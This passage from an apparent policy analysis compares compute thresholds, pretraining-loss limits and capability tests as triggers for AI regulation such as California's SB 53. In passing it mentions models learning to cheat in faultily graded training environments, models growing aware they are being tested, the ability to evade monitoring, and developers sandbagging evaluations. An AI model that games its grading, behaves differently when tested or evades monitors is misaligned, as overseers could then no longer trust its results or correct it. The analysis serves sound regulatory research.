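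At a capability of 200, one more unit of pretraining would replace about four units of reinforcement learning, but the limit on pretraining prevents the developer from making that swap. A utility is in a similar position when it adds capital that produces less than the same money would if spent on labour. The waste can grow much larger than under a compute threshold, because a developer can cross a threshold by paying the compliance cost but can't exceed a firm limit.

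OpenAI's models show how far the substitution can go. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, along with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The last two columns of the table apply hypothetical limits, a loss of 0.89 and a score of 145.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | With a loss limit of 0.89 | With a score limit of 145 |
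|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |

The loss limit blocks the second-weakest of the four models and allows the strongest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. These figures show that developers can substitute one stage for the other, but they don't measure how much harder developers would try to do so under a limit, because no rule pushed OpenAI towards reinforcement learning in those years.

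Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous as well as wasteful, because reinforcement learning is more likely to make a model behave in ways people don't intend. In this stage, a model practises on automatically graded tasks called environments. If the grading is faulty, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That is good evidence that careless reinforcement learning causes harm, but weaker evidence about what a loss limit would do, because developers also use reinforcement learning to make models honest and harmless. The extra training would be more dangerous only if developers added it faster than they could check the environments.

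Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept much of Kaplan's point but still favour a limit. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and that this AI could then build stronger ones despite the limit. They therefore consider a loss limit incomplete and would add other limits later. Their qualified support carries some weight because Westover and Larsen have both worked on rival proposals to cap research compute, which they prefer. Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties, and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

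A loss limit also gives developers a reason to save up better methods. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories would spend a pause finding better ways to train models. A limit on training runs alone would create the same overhang of unused methods. Larsen and colleagues add that another company could steal these methods, and that a developer that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. Almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, including the one they propose, since a company that moves compute away from research can move it back. They consider an overhang harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and they would also limit research on pretraining methods.

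### Making a model look worse

Most companies want their models to score well on tests, but a loss limit would make them want a high loss, which is easy to get. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, and because −ln(0) is infinite, its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. It could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but a company could use subtler ones, such as training the model on data that makes it worse at predicting the test text, or training it to predict several tokens at a time instead of the next one.

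Even honest companies would report figures that don't match. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 900. A model that splits the document into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.72, close to the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. But Anthropic and OpenAI also test on different text, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily create a shared set of test text.

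Similar doubts apply to OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the curve may not be corrected for the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

A developer could game the limit without building a weaker model, and Kaplan thinks it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, then give the model extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They add that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, for example when a company has good reasons to change its training method. They expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and companies to improve the standard over time.

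### Testing what models can do

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's score on a broad capability index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that the public can't use.

A 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 included a capability test. It covered any model likely to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the final version replaced this test with fixed figures. The draft would have kept up with better training methods without amendment, because a developer that reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute would still have been covered.

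Under a capability rule, the most direct way for a developer to avoid the duties is to build a less capable model. If the rule depends on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that leaves that knowledge out of training has done what the legislators wanted. This is a major advantage over an input-based rule, which a developer can avoid by building an equally dangerous model with less of the counted input.

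The less desirable response is to test in ways that understate a model's abilities. A model's score depends on how long it may reason about each problem, so a developer could report results from tests with a short time limit. It could also test a version from before the last stage of training, much as banks trim their balance sheets for a reporting date. An outside tester can set the conditions, but needs access to the model and enough time to draw out its abilities. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being tested, which would make the results less reliable even when the developer is honest.

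A capability rule may also miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Price caps freed utilities from a rule tied to capital, but some companies saved money by letting service get worse where regulators didn't measure it. A developer has the same incentive to neglect risks the test doesn't cover.

### What a compute threshold does well

Comparing compute with the alternatives helps explain why Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter. Compute is known early, outsiders can check it, and it excludes most developers without any testing. At the price used earlier, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the Californian threshold. A company with that budget can calculate that the law's duties don't apply to its own training runs. Under a capability rule with no compute filter, it would have to run the tests to find out.

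| Basis of the rule | Easiest thing for a developer to change | Who can verify it | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final model | Move work to teacher models and data generation | Auditors with training logs, and sometimes cloud providers | Roughly, before training |
| Compute for the whole project | Learn from other developers' open models, or label training as safety work | Auditors with itemised accounts | Roughly, before training, but less exactly |
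| Company revenue | When income arrives | Financial auditors | During the year |
| Spending on AI research | What it calls AI research | Financial auditors with technical help | When it sets its budget |
| Pretraining loss | The training data and method, or the amount of reinforcement learning | Auditors with the pretrained model, code and data | By forecast before training, then during pretraining |
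| Capability tests | How hard it tests, or which skills it trains | Outside testers with the finished model | After most of the training |

If tests then decide which models carry the heavier duties, as Heim and Koessler propose, developers who expect to pass have less incentive to stay below the threshold. If testing costs $1 million and the heavier duties another $24 million, a developer confident that its model is harmless would trim a planned run by no more than 8 percent to stay under 10^26. A developer that expects its model to fail would save the full $25 million by staying under, and might trim a run planned at up to 42 percent above the threshold. The threshold would then work worst for the models that most need testing, unless regulators could also require tests of models below it.

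Better records would help with any count of compute. Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. For example, developers would have to explain why a training run reduced risks to society without making the model more capable. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it may not know how much compute they took, but the invoice shows what they cost, which is another reason to add a cost threshold.

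California's Department of Technology will have to weigh these options in its first review of the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and to match a federal definition where that serves the law's purposes. The department must also consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

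The last three criteria favour compute and revenue over loss and capability tests. None of the five covers how easily a developer can change the number. A parameter count, for example, is simple, verifiable and known early, but developers could get around a limit on it by training smaller models for longer.
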